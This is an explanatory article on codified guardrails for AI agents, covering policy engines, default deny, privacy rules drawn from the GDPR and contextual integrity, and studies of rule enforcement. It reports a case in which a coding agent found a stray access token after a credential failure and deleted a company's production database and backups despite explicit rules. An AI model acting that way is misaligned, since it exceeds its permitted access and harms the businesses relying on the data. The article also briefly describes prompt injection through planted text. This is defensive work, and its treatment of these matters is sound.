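# Codified guardrails for AI agents: turning policy statements into reusable rules on data access and tool use

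## What is a codified guardrail, and why is an instruction in the prompt not enough?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The tools are ordinary software functions. One might search a customer database, while another might send an email or issue a refund. Companies that deploy agents usually already have policies on such actions, in documents written for staff. A codified guardrail is all or part of a sentence from such a document, rewritten as a rule that software checks before the agent's action takes effect. For example, "Refunds of $500 or more need a manager" becomes a check of whether the refund amount in the agent's request is at least $500.

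A simpler option is to paste the policy sentence into the agent's instructions. This often works, but it can't guarantee that the agent will comply. The reason is easiest to see by following a single action from start to finish.

### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose an account manager types "Send Priya the renewal summary for Acme." The program that runs the agent, called the orchestrator or harness, has already given the model a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and a schema for each tool. A tool schema lists the tool's name, arguments and return values. For an email tool, the arguments might be `to`, `subject`, `body` and `attachments`.

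The model looks up Priya in the address book and finds two, a colleague and a former contractor with a private email address. It picks the contractor and produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments. Here the function is `send_email`, and the arguments are the contractor's address and the summary as an attachment.

When a model requests a tool call, it has only produced text. The orchestrator still has to read that text, run the function with the company's credentials and return the result to the model for its next step. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that controls belong at the moment of invocation, because the model can act on the outside world only through the orchestrator. AWS sells a product that puts controls there, which may influence how it ranks the alternatives,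 but its description of the mechanism fits any agent built this way.

Checks can also run at other points. China (2026), in *What is policy as code (PaC)?*, an explainer for IBM, describes filters on the user's prompt, validation of the agent's plan, and logging and output filters afterwards. AWS's gateway also removes any tool that the rules would always block from the list shown to the model. But only a check between proposal and execution can examine the actual recipient and attachment in time to stop the email.

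Two pieces of software handle the call at that point. The enforcement point intercepts it and sends it to the policy engine, which checks it against a set of rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point then applies that decision. This split is older than agents. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, US government guidance on access control by attributes such as job or location, calls the two parts the "policy enforcement point" and the "policy decision point".

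An agent could email the wrong Priya by mistake, but someone could also trick it into sending the same email. The model receives the system prompt, the user's request and everything the tools have returned as one stream of text. If the summary contains a planted line asking for a copy to go to an outside address, the model may act on it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a document, message or tool result for an instruction. A rule in the system prompt is part of the same stream, and models do not reliably separate commands from data, as AWS points out.

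### Four places for one sentence

The policy "do not email customer data outside the company" could go in the system prompt, in the agent's own code, or in a policy engine outside the agent. A judge model could also apply it. This is a second language model or a classifier that decides whether a call complies with a rule written in prose.

| Where the sentence sits | What it guarantees | What gets past it | Who can audit it |
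|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing; it makes a breach less likely | A wrong guess by the model; prompt injection; a long session that pushes the instruction out of view | Anyone can read the sentence, but only logs and tests show whether the agent kept to it |
| The agent's own code | The coded condition holds for every call that runs through that code | A second tool, or a second agent, that lacks the check | Engineers who can read that codebase |
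| Judge model | Nothing about a single email; an error rate that testers can measure over many | Phrasing the judge misreads; text planted to mislead it | Anyone can read its instructions and sample its verdicts, but nobody can work out the next verdict from them |
| Policy engine outside the agent | The same decision for the same call and the same facts, on all traffic routed through it | Calls that take another route; facts the engine lacks | Security or compliance staff, without reading the agent's code |

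Lambert (2026) writes in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* that the problem with the system prompt is that "the control and the actor live in the same location". Lambert, a developer who built a personal assistant, moved the control into the harness, where a flag marks some tools as read-only. A call to any tool without the flag goes into a queue, and the user has to approve it in an app within ten minutes. The call that runs must match the approved one byte for byte. A separate policy engine would probably add little for one person with one agent.

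A policy engine becomes worthwhile once there is a second agent. AWS says that checks in agent or tool code are more robust than prompts but become hard to audit when they are scattered across many tools and services. A privacy officer checking whether the email rule holds would have to find and read every function that can send an email, in every codebase. With an engine, the rule sits in one file with a change history, written in a language made for such rules (AWS uses Cedar). AWS says that auditors without a technical background can read these files, but they may have difficulty with some of its own examples, which contain lines like `principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Platinum"`.

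An engine can only check information it receives. An email tool call includes the recipient's address, so a rule can easily compare its domain with the company's. But the call doesn't show whether the attachment holds customer data, unless another system has labelled the file. AWS distinguishes facts the model can't alter, such as a customer tier carried in the user's signed login token, from arguments the model wrote. A rule can restrict those arguments to allowed values. But if the email tool had an argument `contains_customer_data` and the model filled it in, a rule that relied on it would still depend on the model to give the right answer.

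A judge model can recognise a customer list that someone has retyped as a friendly paragraph, which a domain check cannot, but its verdicts are less certain. In August 2025, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, recommended reviewing AI-written code with deterministic engines for clear yes-or-no rules, and with language models and people for the grey areas. The same mixture seems right for the email policy, with the engine checking the domain and a judge model reading the body. The policy sentence can also stay in the prompt, where it can help keep the agent from proposing emails that the engine will refuse.

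### Permit, forbid and the default

An engine of this kind has permit rules, which allow calls, and forbid rules, which block calls even when a permit rule matches. One of AWS's examples has a permit rule for refunds under $500 and a forbid rule for refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The engine allows a $200 refund on last week's order. A $200 refund on an order from four months ago matches both rules, so the engine refuses it. A $600 refund on last week's order matches neither rule, and the engine refuses it too, because it blocks any call that no rule permits, a policy known as default deny. The sequence of the rules in the file makes no difference.

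Default deny matters most for actions that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. Suppose a company allows everything except emails to outside addresses, and a developer later adds a tool that creates public links to files. The agent can now share customer data through a link, because no rule forbids it. Under default deny, the agent can't use the new tool until someone writes a rule permitting it.

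*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes this argument under the name "fail-safe defaults", one of its eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and credits the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. A mistake in a list of what is permitted tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of what is forbidden tends to let something through, possibly for years. The drawback of listing what is permitted is wrongly blocked calls, which the policy allows but the rule refuses.

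A related idea, failing closed, concerns the check rather than the rules. A system fails closed if it refuses a call when the check breaks down or lacks the facts it needs, for instance because the staff directory is offline and the engine can't look up whether Priya is an employee. Lambert's harness does a version of this by treating an unmarked tool as one that can write.

Two more of the 1975 principles apply to agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. For an agent, this depends largely on which credentials it holds or can find. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. An engine that inspects every call to `send_email` achieves little if the agent can also reach the mail server from a command line. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by remembering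 the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed. They offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

### Policy as code before agents

Cloud engineers built most of this machinery in the 2010s to control their own fast and occasionally disastrous changes, and none of it was invented for language models. Teams had begun to describe servers and networks in files that software applied automatically, a practice known as infrastructure as code. Policies, however, stayed in PDFs and wikis, as China recounts, and people enforced them by hand. According to HashiCorp's *Why Policy as Code*, organisations with governance requirements typically interrupted the automated workflow with ticketing queues. These interruptions were tolerable when releases were rare, but much less so for teams that released several times a day.

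HashiCorp, which makes the infrastructure tool Terraform, announced a policy framework called Sentinel in 2017. Terraform produces a plan listing the changes it would make, and Sentinel tests that plan before Terraform applies it. One sample rule rejects any resource without tags, and another allows only four sizes of machine. Rules have three levels of enforcement. An advisory rule only warns. A soft-mandatory rule can be overridden by someone with sufficient permissions, which leaves an audit trail. A hard-mandatory rule allows no override. AWS later pointed to the same gap between a model's proposal and the tool's execution.

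The other landmark is Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine (the "agent" in its name has nothing to do with AI). In Cloud Native Now's *Open Policy Agent 101*, its co-founder dates it to 2016. Any program can send it structured data and get a decision back. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* calls this decoupling decisions from enforcement. The engine entered CNCF's programme for young projects in April 2018 and graduated in February 2021. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021) names Goldman Sachs, Netflix and T-Mobile among its production users, and cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents used it for at least two purposes. The survey covered organisations already interested in the engine, so it doesn't measure market share.

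In January 2019 several companies, including Google and Microsoft, began Gatekeeper, an offshoot that connects the engine to Kubernetes, the standard system for running software across clusters of machines. Gatekeeper came with a standard library of policies for common needs, such as which sources of software a cluster may use (CNCF, 2019). Companies can share such a library because every Kubernetes cluster describes its objects in the same format. Agents' tools have no such common format by default. For example, one company's email tool has an argument `to`, while another's has `recipients`.

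### The database deletion of April 2026

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. The account comes mainly from a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, and Leib (2026) covered it for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when a credential failed to match. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

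The agent needed an access token to do this, and it found one in an unrelated file, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Using it, the agent deleted the production volume and the backups stored with it in a single call that took nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. On Saturday, businesses that used PocketOS had people at the counter whose bookings they could no longer see. Railway later recovered the data from separate disaster backups.

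Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. When asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" without a request from the user, and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. That confession is weak evidence, since such statements are generated text and do not show that the system understood what it had done, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the quoted rule, read literally, didn't cover the case. Crane reads it as a plain violation. On either reading, the protection depended on the model extending the rule to a new situation and then obeying it. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that much seems right.

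Least privilege is the obvious candidate for a control that would have applied, but Railway and Crane give different accounts of how far a token could be restricted. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token had account-wide scope, the broadest available, and that narrower scopes existed but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane maintains that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single project or environment but, apart from a scheme for third-party apps, none limited to a single kind of operation. So a token limited to the production project, where Crane's customers' domains were presumably kept, might still have been able to delete the production volume. The job needed a rule that permitted domain changes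 and denied everything else by default.

A policy engine in front of the agent's listed tools might well have missed the call, because the agent sent it from a command line straight to Railway's interface. A rule about a tool named `delete_volume` would have had nothing to match. Lambert thinks that a confirmation step like the one in his assistant would have stopped the deletion. It would have if the command line itself counted as a tool that can write, but a coding agent would then need a great many confirmations. Complete mediation would instead put the check in Railway's own interface, which every request to delete the volume has to pass through. Railway did change that interface, though not by adding the confirmation step Crane wanted. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the interface would still go through but could be reversed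 for 48 hours, as deletions from its dashboard already could.

The episode also weakens Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 argument for default deny. They considered a wrongful refusal safe because it would be quickly detected, presumably because the user would complain. The agent at PocketOS met something like a refusal when its credential failed, and it responded by looking for another one.

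## How does "respect user privacy" become a set of rules?

PocketOS needed a simple rule that let the agent change web domains and do nothing else. "Respect user privacy" is harder to turn into a rule because it doesn't specify a tool, a type of data or a recipient. Someone has to supply all three before software can check a tool call against it.

An online retailer in the EU might have a support agent with four tools. `get_customer(customer_id, fields)` returns chosen fields from a customer's record, and `get_orders(customer_id)` returns the customer's orders with their tracking numbers. `send_email(to, subject, body)` sends a message to any address, and `open_case(customer_id, text)` leaves a note for the retailer's staff. Customer 4471 logs in and writes that her coffee machine hasn't arrived. Each step the agent takes to help her moves personal data. It will probably look up the order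 and her address, ask the courier about the parcel and email her the answer. If the parcel is lost, it will open a case.

### The duties inside the sentence

Article 5 of the GDPR, in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), offers a first breakdown of privacy into principles for handling personal data. Under purpose limitation, the retailer must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not then process it in ways incompatible with them. Under data minimisation, the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. Integrity and confidentiality requires appropriate security, including protection against unauthorised processing.

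The company also has a duty to disclose data to the customer it describes. Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them, with some exceptions. Even without that right, an agent wouldn't protect anyone's privacy by refusing to tell customer 4471 where her own parcel was.

Data minimisation can't become a rule until someone has named the purpose for using the data. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* states that a company may process only the data it needs for the purpose it has indicated. The customer's postal address is needed to trace a parcel, but not to explain how to descale the machine.

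Article 5 also requires the retailer to show that it complies. A policy engine's log of decisions would help with this, but only for calls that pass through the engine. Some of the article's other principles, such as keeping data accurate, are harder to turn into a check on a single call.

### Naming the flows

The duties still leave open which calls to refuse. Describing each movement of data separately helps settle that, and a theory called contextual integrity provides a way to do so. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) used the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where nothing is secret. A later restatement, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, tenants lose no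 privacy by giving landlords details of their finances, because people expect this when they rent a home.

The five parameters of a norm of this kind are the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the data is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition on which the data moves. Consent is the most familiar condition, but a legal requirement or a promise of confidentiality can also be one. Nissenbaum wants all five specified, because a description that omits one is ambiguous, and people may fill the gap differently. She does allow shortcuts in a closed setting such as a hospital's own system, where it's usually safe to assume that the subject is the patient.

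For the retailer's agent, the main flows look like this:

| Sender | Recipient | Subject | Data type | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Agent | Customer | Orders, tracking number | The customer has logged in to that account |
| Customer database | Agent | Customer | Name, postal address | The request is about a delivery |
| Agent | Customer | Customer | Delivery status | The message goes to the email address on the account |
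| Agent | Courier | Customer | Tracking number | The agent has read nothing confidential |
| Agent | Retailer's staff | Customer | Description of the problem | The text contains no identity number |

The agent receives data in the first two rows and sends it in the rest. Permission to receive data doesn't include permission to send it on. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on agents that disclose data through tool calls, gives the example of a postal address, which may be appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request. A list of who may read the customer database wouldn't prevent the second disclosure, because it doesn't restrict what happens to the address after it is read.

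Purpose comes first among the GDPR duties above, but the table has no column for it and includes it in the condition "the request is about a delivery". Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked on formal versions of the theory, has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for use, and she writes that she is "increasingly persuaded". One of her reasons is that a company can get around restrictions on data flowing between it and another firm by buying that firm, because the data then doesn't have to flow anywhere. The retailer has a smaller version of this problem if its marketing team and its support agent share a database.

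### Five rules in pseudo-code

Each row of the table gives one rule, written as a permit or a forbid under default deny.

```
# Own record only
permit get_customer, get_orders, open_case
when   call.customer_id == session.customer_id

# Only the fields the task needs
forbid get_customer
unless every field in call.fields
       is in fields_for[session.task]

# No external recipient
permit send_email
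when   every address in call.to
       is in staff_directory
       or is session.customer_email
       or is in approved_partners

# No external message after a confidential read
forbid send_email
when   session.labels_read includes CONFIDENTIAL
       and some address in call.to
           is not in staff_directory
           and is not session.customer_email

# No identity number in free text
forbid send_email, open_case
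when   free_text(call) contains an identity number
```

The names beginning with `call` refer to what the model wrote in its request. The rest has to come from somewhere else.

| Rule | Facts it needs, and their source | A call that goes through | A call it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own record only | Customer number in the call; customer number in the signed login token | `get_orders(4471)` while customer 4471 is logged in | `get_orders(4472)` in the same session, to check on her husband's parcel |
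| Only the fields needed | Fields in the call; task, from the menu option the customer chose; list of fields for each task, from the privacy office | Name and postal address, for a late delivery | The same two fields, for a question about descaling |
| No external recipient | Addresses in the call; staff directory; email address on the account; partner list, from the legal team | A delivery update to the address on the account | The same update to another address that the customer typed into the chat |
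| No external message after a confidential read | Addresses in the call; the directory and account address, as above; labels of the fields the agent has read, recorded by the enforcement point | A query to the courier after the agent has read the order and address | The same query after the agent has also read the fraud notes |
| No identity number | Text in the call; a pattern for each type of number | A case note that the machine arrived with a cracked tank | The same note with the customer's national identity number added |

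In most of the rules, the engine compares something the model wrote with something the model can't alter. *Ghost in the Context* (2026), a paper on keeping policies intact inside agents, makes this a design rule. Authority has to come from sources such as the organisation's policy, authenticated records or the user's explicit confirmation. Containing the words "system policy" doesn't give a document authority, and the same applies to a customer's message that says "I have been verified as customer 4472". The paper also has rules refer to fixed identifiers instead of phrases such as "this repo", so the first rule here compares customer numbers instead of referring to "this customer".

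The fields rule depends on `get_customer` having a `fields` argument. If the tool always returned the whole record, the engine would have nothing to compare, and the retailer would have to change the tool or filter its result before the model sees it. The rule also depends on the menu. A chat about a late delivery can turn into a demand for a refund, and if the agent could update `session.task` itself, the model would again partly control what it can read. Asking the customer to click "refund" is clumsier but keeps `session.task` outside the model's control.

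Of the five rules, only the one on confidential reads depends on what the agent did earlier, which makes it a temporal rule. It is also the least precise. Suppose customer 4471 asks for a refund, and the agent reads the fraud notes and then tries to email the courier to confirm that the parcel never arrived. The engine blocks the email, even though it contains only a tracking number. The policy would presumably allow that email, so this is a wrongly blocked call. The agent could avoid the block by asking the courier before opening the notes, or staff could send the query. The retailer may accept the inconvenience because the engine can't detect whether an email draws on the notes.

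A pattern that detects identity numbers will miss one that the model has spelled out in words, and it may match an order number with as many digits.

### The choices the sentence left open

Writing the five rules required several decisions that "respect user privacy" doesn't cover. For example, if the recipient rule were simply "no external recipient", the agent couldn't email the customer or share data with the courier, which the retailer needs for deliveries. An engineer could add both to a list of allowed recipients in a few minutes, but the legal team has to determine whether the courier's contract covers the data and remove the courier when the contract ends.

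Under the rule on customer records, the agent refuses a question about a husband's parcel. Many shops would want it to answer, but some customers would strongly object. The head of customer service and the privacy officer have to decide together whether to allow this, and whether logging in requires a password or just an order number and a postcode. A courier can deliver without a phone number but fails less often with one, so someone who knows the delivery operation has to judge whether the number is "necessary". The security team would naturally own the list of identity numbers, and whoever runs the fraud desk should decide whether its notes are confidential.

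A harder conflict arises if customer 4471 asks for everything the retailer holds on her. The fields rule blocks this because no task on the menu needs the whole record. Under Article 15, however, she should probably receive a copy, possibly without some of the fraud notes. No rule for the agent can resolve this conflict, so it makes sense to add a menu option that sends such requests to a trained person.

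*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to letting a language model make these choices. The system places a gate between an assistant and the documents of an imaginary clinic. Each document has a label with its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. For documents about an individual, the gate also requires the person asking to have an assigned relationship with that individual, so a doctor can't open the chart of a colleague's patient. The gate doesn't use the wording of the request. With labels written by the researchers, its decisions were correct for all 2,520 pairings of 24 people with 105 documents, which shows only that the code follows its specification.

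Six models, in seven configurations, then wrote the labels instead. They gave 78–86% of documents the right level of sensitivity, but the weakest configuration reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23%. That low figure measures agreement with choices that Thornton and colleagues made, and a real clinic might have chosen differently. The models' answers also varied when the researchers repeated an identical request five times, changing between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the configuration. In a separate test on 214 flows from court cases under HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, the most accurate configuration got 87.8% right but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits.

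Thornton and colleagues conclude that models can describe what a document contains but can't decide who should receive it, which is a decision for someone accountable. Even the law leaves some of these decisions open. HIPAA may limit who can see a patient's record, but it doesn't specify which nurse should. For the retailer, this suggests a model could reasonably flag a new database field as personal data, while a named person decides which tasks may use it.

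### Earlier attempts to encode privacy

Researchers had expressed contextual integrity in logic long before companies deployed AI agents. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum et al., 2006) wrote the framework's norms as formulas in temporal logic, which can refer to earlier and later events. The formulas could express many of the notions in HIPAA and in US laws on children's online privacy and financial records. Standard procedures for the logic could then decide several questions about compliance.

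Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, reported the next step, a complete formalisation of the HIPAA Privacy Rule and the US financial privacy law. They sorted the clauses into positive norms, which permit a disclosure if a condition holds, and negative norms, which permit it only if a condition holds. A disclosure complies when

(P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ … ∧ Nₘ)

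is true, where the Ps are the positive norms that apply to it and the Ns are the negative ones. In words, at least one permission must hold and every restriction must be satisfied. The retailer's engine does much the same with its permit and forbid rules.

One example from Datta and colleagues, simplified from HIPAA, lets a hospital send health information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. Software can look up the doctor in a staff database and the consent in a log, but it has nowhere to look up the purpose. Datta and colleagues therefore let each condition be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of the policy as the logs allow and returns the rest, which may go to a human auditor. They tested it against the whole Privacy Rule on simulated logs, and it scaled to logs of realistic size. The retailer's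 rules avoid "unknown" only by treating a menu choice as the purpose, and the privacy officer should probably know that.

Microsoft tried the idea on live systems. In 2014 Sen, Guha and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems*, described a policy language called Legalease and a data inventory called Grok, which together checked the programs that analyse data for the search engine Bing. Lawyers wrote the company's privacy promises, and specialists known as privacy champions interpreted them for each product in a long series of meetings. Legalease was meant to let those people write the rules themselves. It nests exceptions inside rules, much as legal prose does. The promise not to use full IP addresses for advertising becomes:

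```
DENY DataType IPAddress
     UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
  ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

An exception affects only the clause around it, so a policy writer can add one without rereading the entire policy. Sen and colleagues encoded all of Bing's and Google's public promises about storing and using data on their servers. They also gave 12 Microsoft employees, mostly privacy champions with little coding experience, one page of instructions and nine clauses to encode. The participants took 14 minutes on average and scored 4.65 out of 5 for correctness. The result is impressive, but it comes from a small group of volunteers who chose from lists of terms that the researchers had prepared.

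Most of the work went into identifying which data the word "IPAddress" referred to. Bing's programs stored their data in tens of millions of files, and developers had named the columns however they liked. Grok assigned likely labels by matching column names against patterns, which took one person a week to write. A pattern for email addresses also matched `emailResponseRate`, which held a number, and the team eventually listed about 2,500 exceptions. The retailer's pattern for identity numbers will probably need similar corrections. Grok then followed the data from program to program and copied the labels. The researchers asked only 12 development teams to confirm the labels at the most influential points, which gave them reliable labels for 60% of the graph.

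The system covered about 77,000 jobs a day, and a full check of the policy took ten minutes. But it worked from records of jobs that had already run and produced a ranked list of suspected violations for auditors, whereas an agent's guardrail has to check an action, such as sending an email, before the agent takes it.

Meta's Policy Zones blocks prohibited uses of data while programs run. Meta's engineers had previously relied on "if" statements in code and on access lists for separate datasets (Meta, 2024). These needed constant audits as the code changed, and they didn't scale once a requirement crossed dozens of systems. With Policy Zones, an engineer attaches a label to the data, and separate rules define the purposes for which programs may use anything with that label. Meta separated labels from rules because its first version combined them, which led to conflicts that were hard to untangle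 when data from several sources came together. New restrictions start in a logging mode that records violations, and engineers fix these before switching on enforcement.

According to Meta (2025), the central principle is that data derived from a restricted source must be at least as restricted as the source. The retailer's rules lack this principle. The agent could read the fraud notes and copy a line into a case, and no rule would block this because staff are allowed to see the line. If the agent also had a tool for reading cases, it could open that case in a new session and email the contents to the courier, because the case has no CONFIDENTIAL label. To prevent this, `open_case` would have to give each new case the labels of everything the agent had already read in the session.

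Inheritance leads to a problem Meta calls label creep. By default, even an incidental read of restricted data restricts everything the program produces afterwards, so a lot of harmless data soon carries a label. Meta addresses this through reclassification, a controlled process in which engineers mark a point where the label may stop. For the retailer, a case that records only "refund approved" might lose its label this way, if someone is willing to vouch for it.

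According to Meta, the system controls access to millions of datasets and checks tens of millions of data flows a day. These figures show that run-time enforcement is feasible on a very large scale, but they don't measure its accuracy. Meta also writes that integration took years and that a single complex requirement could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. A retailer with four tools has a much smaller job, but its rules also have to apply to text that a model composes freely. Meta's warehouse checks mostly deal with database queries that software can parse.

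### A test with rules drawn from HIPAA

None of these systems governed an AI agent. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, December 2025) reported an experiment comparing an assistant that had guardrails derived from HIPAA with an otherwise identical one without them.

The rules came from a pipeline that uses language models to translate policy documents. It splits a document into paragraphs and picks out those likely to contain an obligation or a prohibition. A model turns each one into a structured record, with fields for who must act, what data is involved, the conditions, the exceptions and the requirement. The pipeline then checks the records for faults, such as a missing scope, and a model repairs them. It can also run a logical check for contradictions. Finally, it merges duplicates and marks each rule as testable or not.

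The pipeline extracted 94 rules from the HIPAA Privacy Rule, leaving 77 after merging. It marked 86% of those as testable, but only 31 could be tested from the model's inputs and outputs alone. The others need evidence such as logs or system settings. The run cost about $4 and took at most an hour, while an experienced person would need an estimated 6 to 10 hours.

The rules generated by Datla and colleagues' pipeline match human work mainly in finding the right passages, although the researchers describe the rules as a close match. For HIPAA, the pipeline produced a rule for 76% of the passages that human annotators had marked. When the researchers compared the rules' contents field by field, the average similarity was only 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone would need to read such rules closely before enforcing them.

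The researchers tested three of the rules that can be checked from inputs and outputs. One allows the use of health information only as HIPAA permits, one bans the use of genetic information in insurance underwriting, and one requires the disclosure of payments for marketing. They encoded these in Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit as output rails, which check the assistant's answer before the user receives it. The test used 20 ordinary prompts, 20 obfuscated prompts, and 20 "compositional" prompts, which presumably combine several requests. A judge model compared each answer with a description of the rule and returned pass or fail. The table gives the share of answers that broke a rule.

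| Prompts | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Obfuscated | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Compositional | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| All 60 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The large fall from 34% to 5% comes almost entirely from the prompts designed to cause trouble, since the assistant almost never broke the rules on ordinary requests anyway. The exact rates deserve some caution. With 20 prompts in a group and one verdict on each, every rate would be a multiple of 5%. Most aren't, so they must be averages over something more, and Datla and colleagues don't explain what.

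The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, putting the same three rules in the assistant's instructions. Some of the improvement might have come from telling the model what HIPAA requires. The researchers didn't count how often the rails blocked an answer that the law allows, so a rail that refused to answer anything about health would have received the best possible score, zero.

For the retailer, the results are most relevant to the rule about identity numbers, because that rule also checks free text. The assistant in the experiment answered questions but called no tools, so the experiment didn't test whether the rails could stop a record lookup or an email to the wrong person.

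## Which requirements can be written as rules, and which cannot?

A ban on identity numbers in case notes was fairly easy to turn into a rule, but "respect user privacy" was not. Most company policies contain both kinds of sentence, and the proportions matter to anyone deciding whether to codify a policy. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tried to measure those proportions in three linked studies at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*.

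### Goals and verifiable rules

In the first study, Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the security and safety of agents that call tools. They call a requirement verifiable if someone with the policy and a record of the agent's actions could prove that the actions comply. A ban on cancelling a flight that the customer has already partly flown is verifiable. "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" is only a goal, because the benchmark that contains it doesn't define "unsafe". By the same test, "respect user privacy" is also a goal.

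Of the 80 benchmarks, 68 (85%) gave the agent either no security or safety requirements (49) or only goals (19). Another five were unclear. The remaining seven had verifiable requirements, though in two of them each requirement applied to a single task.

Benchmarks without written requirements still penalize agents for breaking unwritten ones. In one, agents must refuse to help forge a passport without being told that safety outranks the user's request. Unwritten requirements can also conflict in ways that no sensible rule could reconcile. When Hong and colleagues tried to work out the privacy rules behind a benchmark on customer records, they found that agents were supposed to refuse the question "Considering recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?" but answer it when it began "After assessing recent discussions".

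The 85% describes what researchers chose to write down for their tests. It doesn't show how many companies have vague policies.

### Six types of check

The second study examined which verifiable requirements ordinary code could enforce. It used the rules for an airline's customer-service agent in τ²-Bench and for an in-car voice assistant in CAR-bench. For MedAgentBench, which tests a medical-records assistant, the researchers had language models write a policy of 88 requirements. They then compared each requirement with six types of "symbolic guardrail", checks that code can settle by logic alone.

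| Type | What it does | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Checks a call's arguments against the records before the function runs | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to this user |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output in the wrong form | Reject anything that is neither a valid call to an airline tool nor a message to the user |
| Temporal logic | Restricts the order of calls | Block all other tools until `authenticate_user` succeeds |
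| Information flow | Restricts where data can travel | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Makes code, not the model, ask the user to confirm | Ask before every call to `cancel_ticket` |
| Response template | Replaces the model's wording with fixed text | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |

At least one type of rule could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), made up of 42 of 51 airline requirements, 17 of 18 car requirements and 34 of 57 medical records requirements. Of the 93, 95% needed only the simpler types, which exclude temporal logic and information flow. API validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable airline requirements. Many of these checks arguably belonged in the tools from the start, since the airline benchmark's software lets an agent cancel a flight that has already flown.

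The requirements that code couldn't enforce fell into four groups. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral with patients. Some banned made-up information. Others set out a conversational procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's. The last group needed common sense. For instance, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and customers can ask in many ways. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

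### Violations and task success

In the third study, the researchers implemented the guardrails in code and ran the agents with and without them. The full policy was in the system prompt in both cases.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
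| Car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, 50 hostile tasks | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With guardrails, violations fell to zero in every test, but this was guaranteed because the researchers counted violations with the same checks that the guardrails use to refuse calls. The results with the prompt alone are more informative. Models often broke rules stated in the prompt, although models newer than GPT-5 probably do so less often.

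More surprisingly, task success rose in every comparison, even though refusals might be expected to get in the agent's way. The gains were statistically significant for the car and medical records tasks but not for the airline tasks, where GPT-5's gain was one task in 50. Based on the logs, Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with an explanation stops the agent from finishing with a wrong result and lets it try something else. At PocketOS, the agent tried something else by finding another credential, but the benchmark agents had no command line or stray tokens to use.

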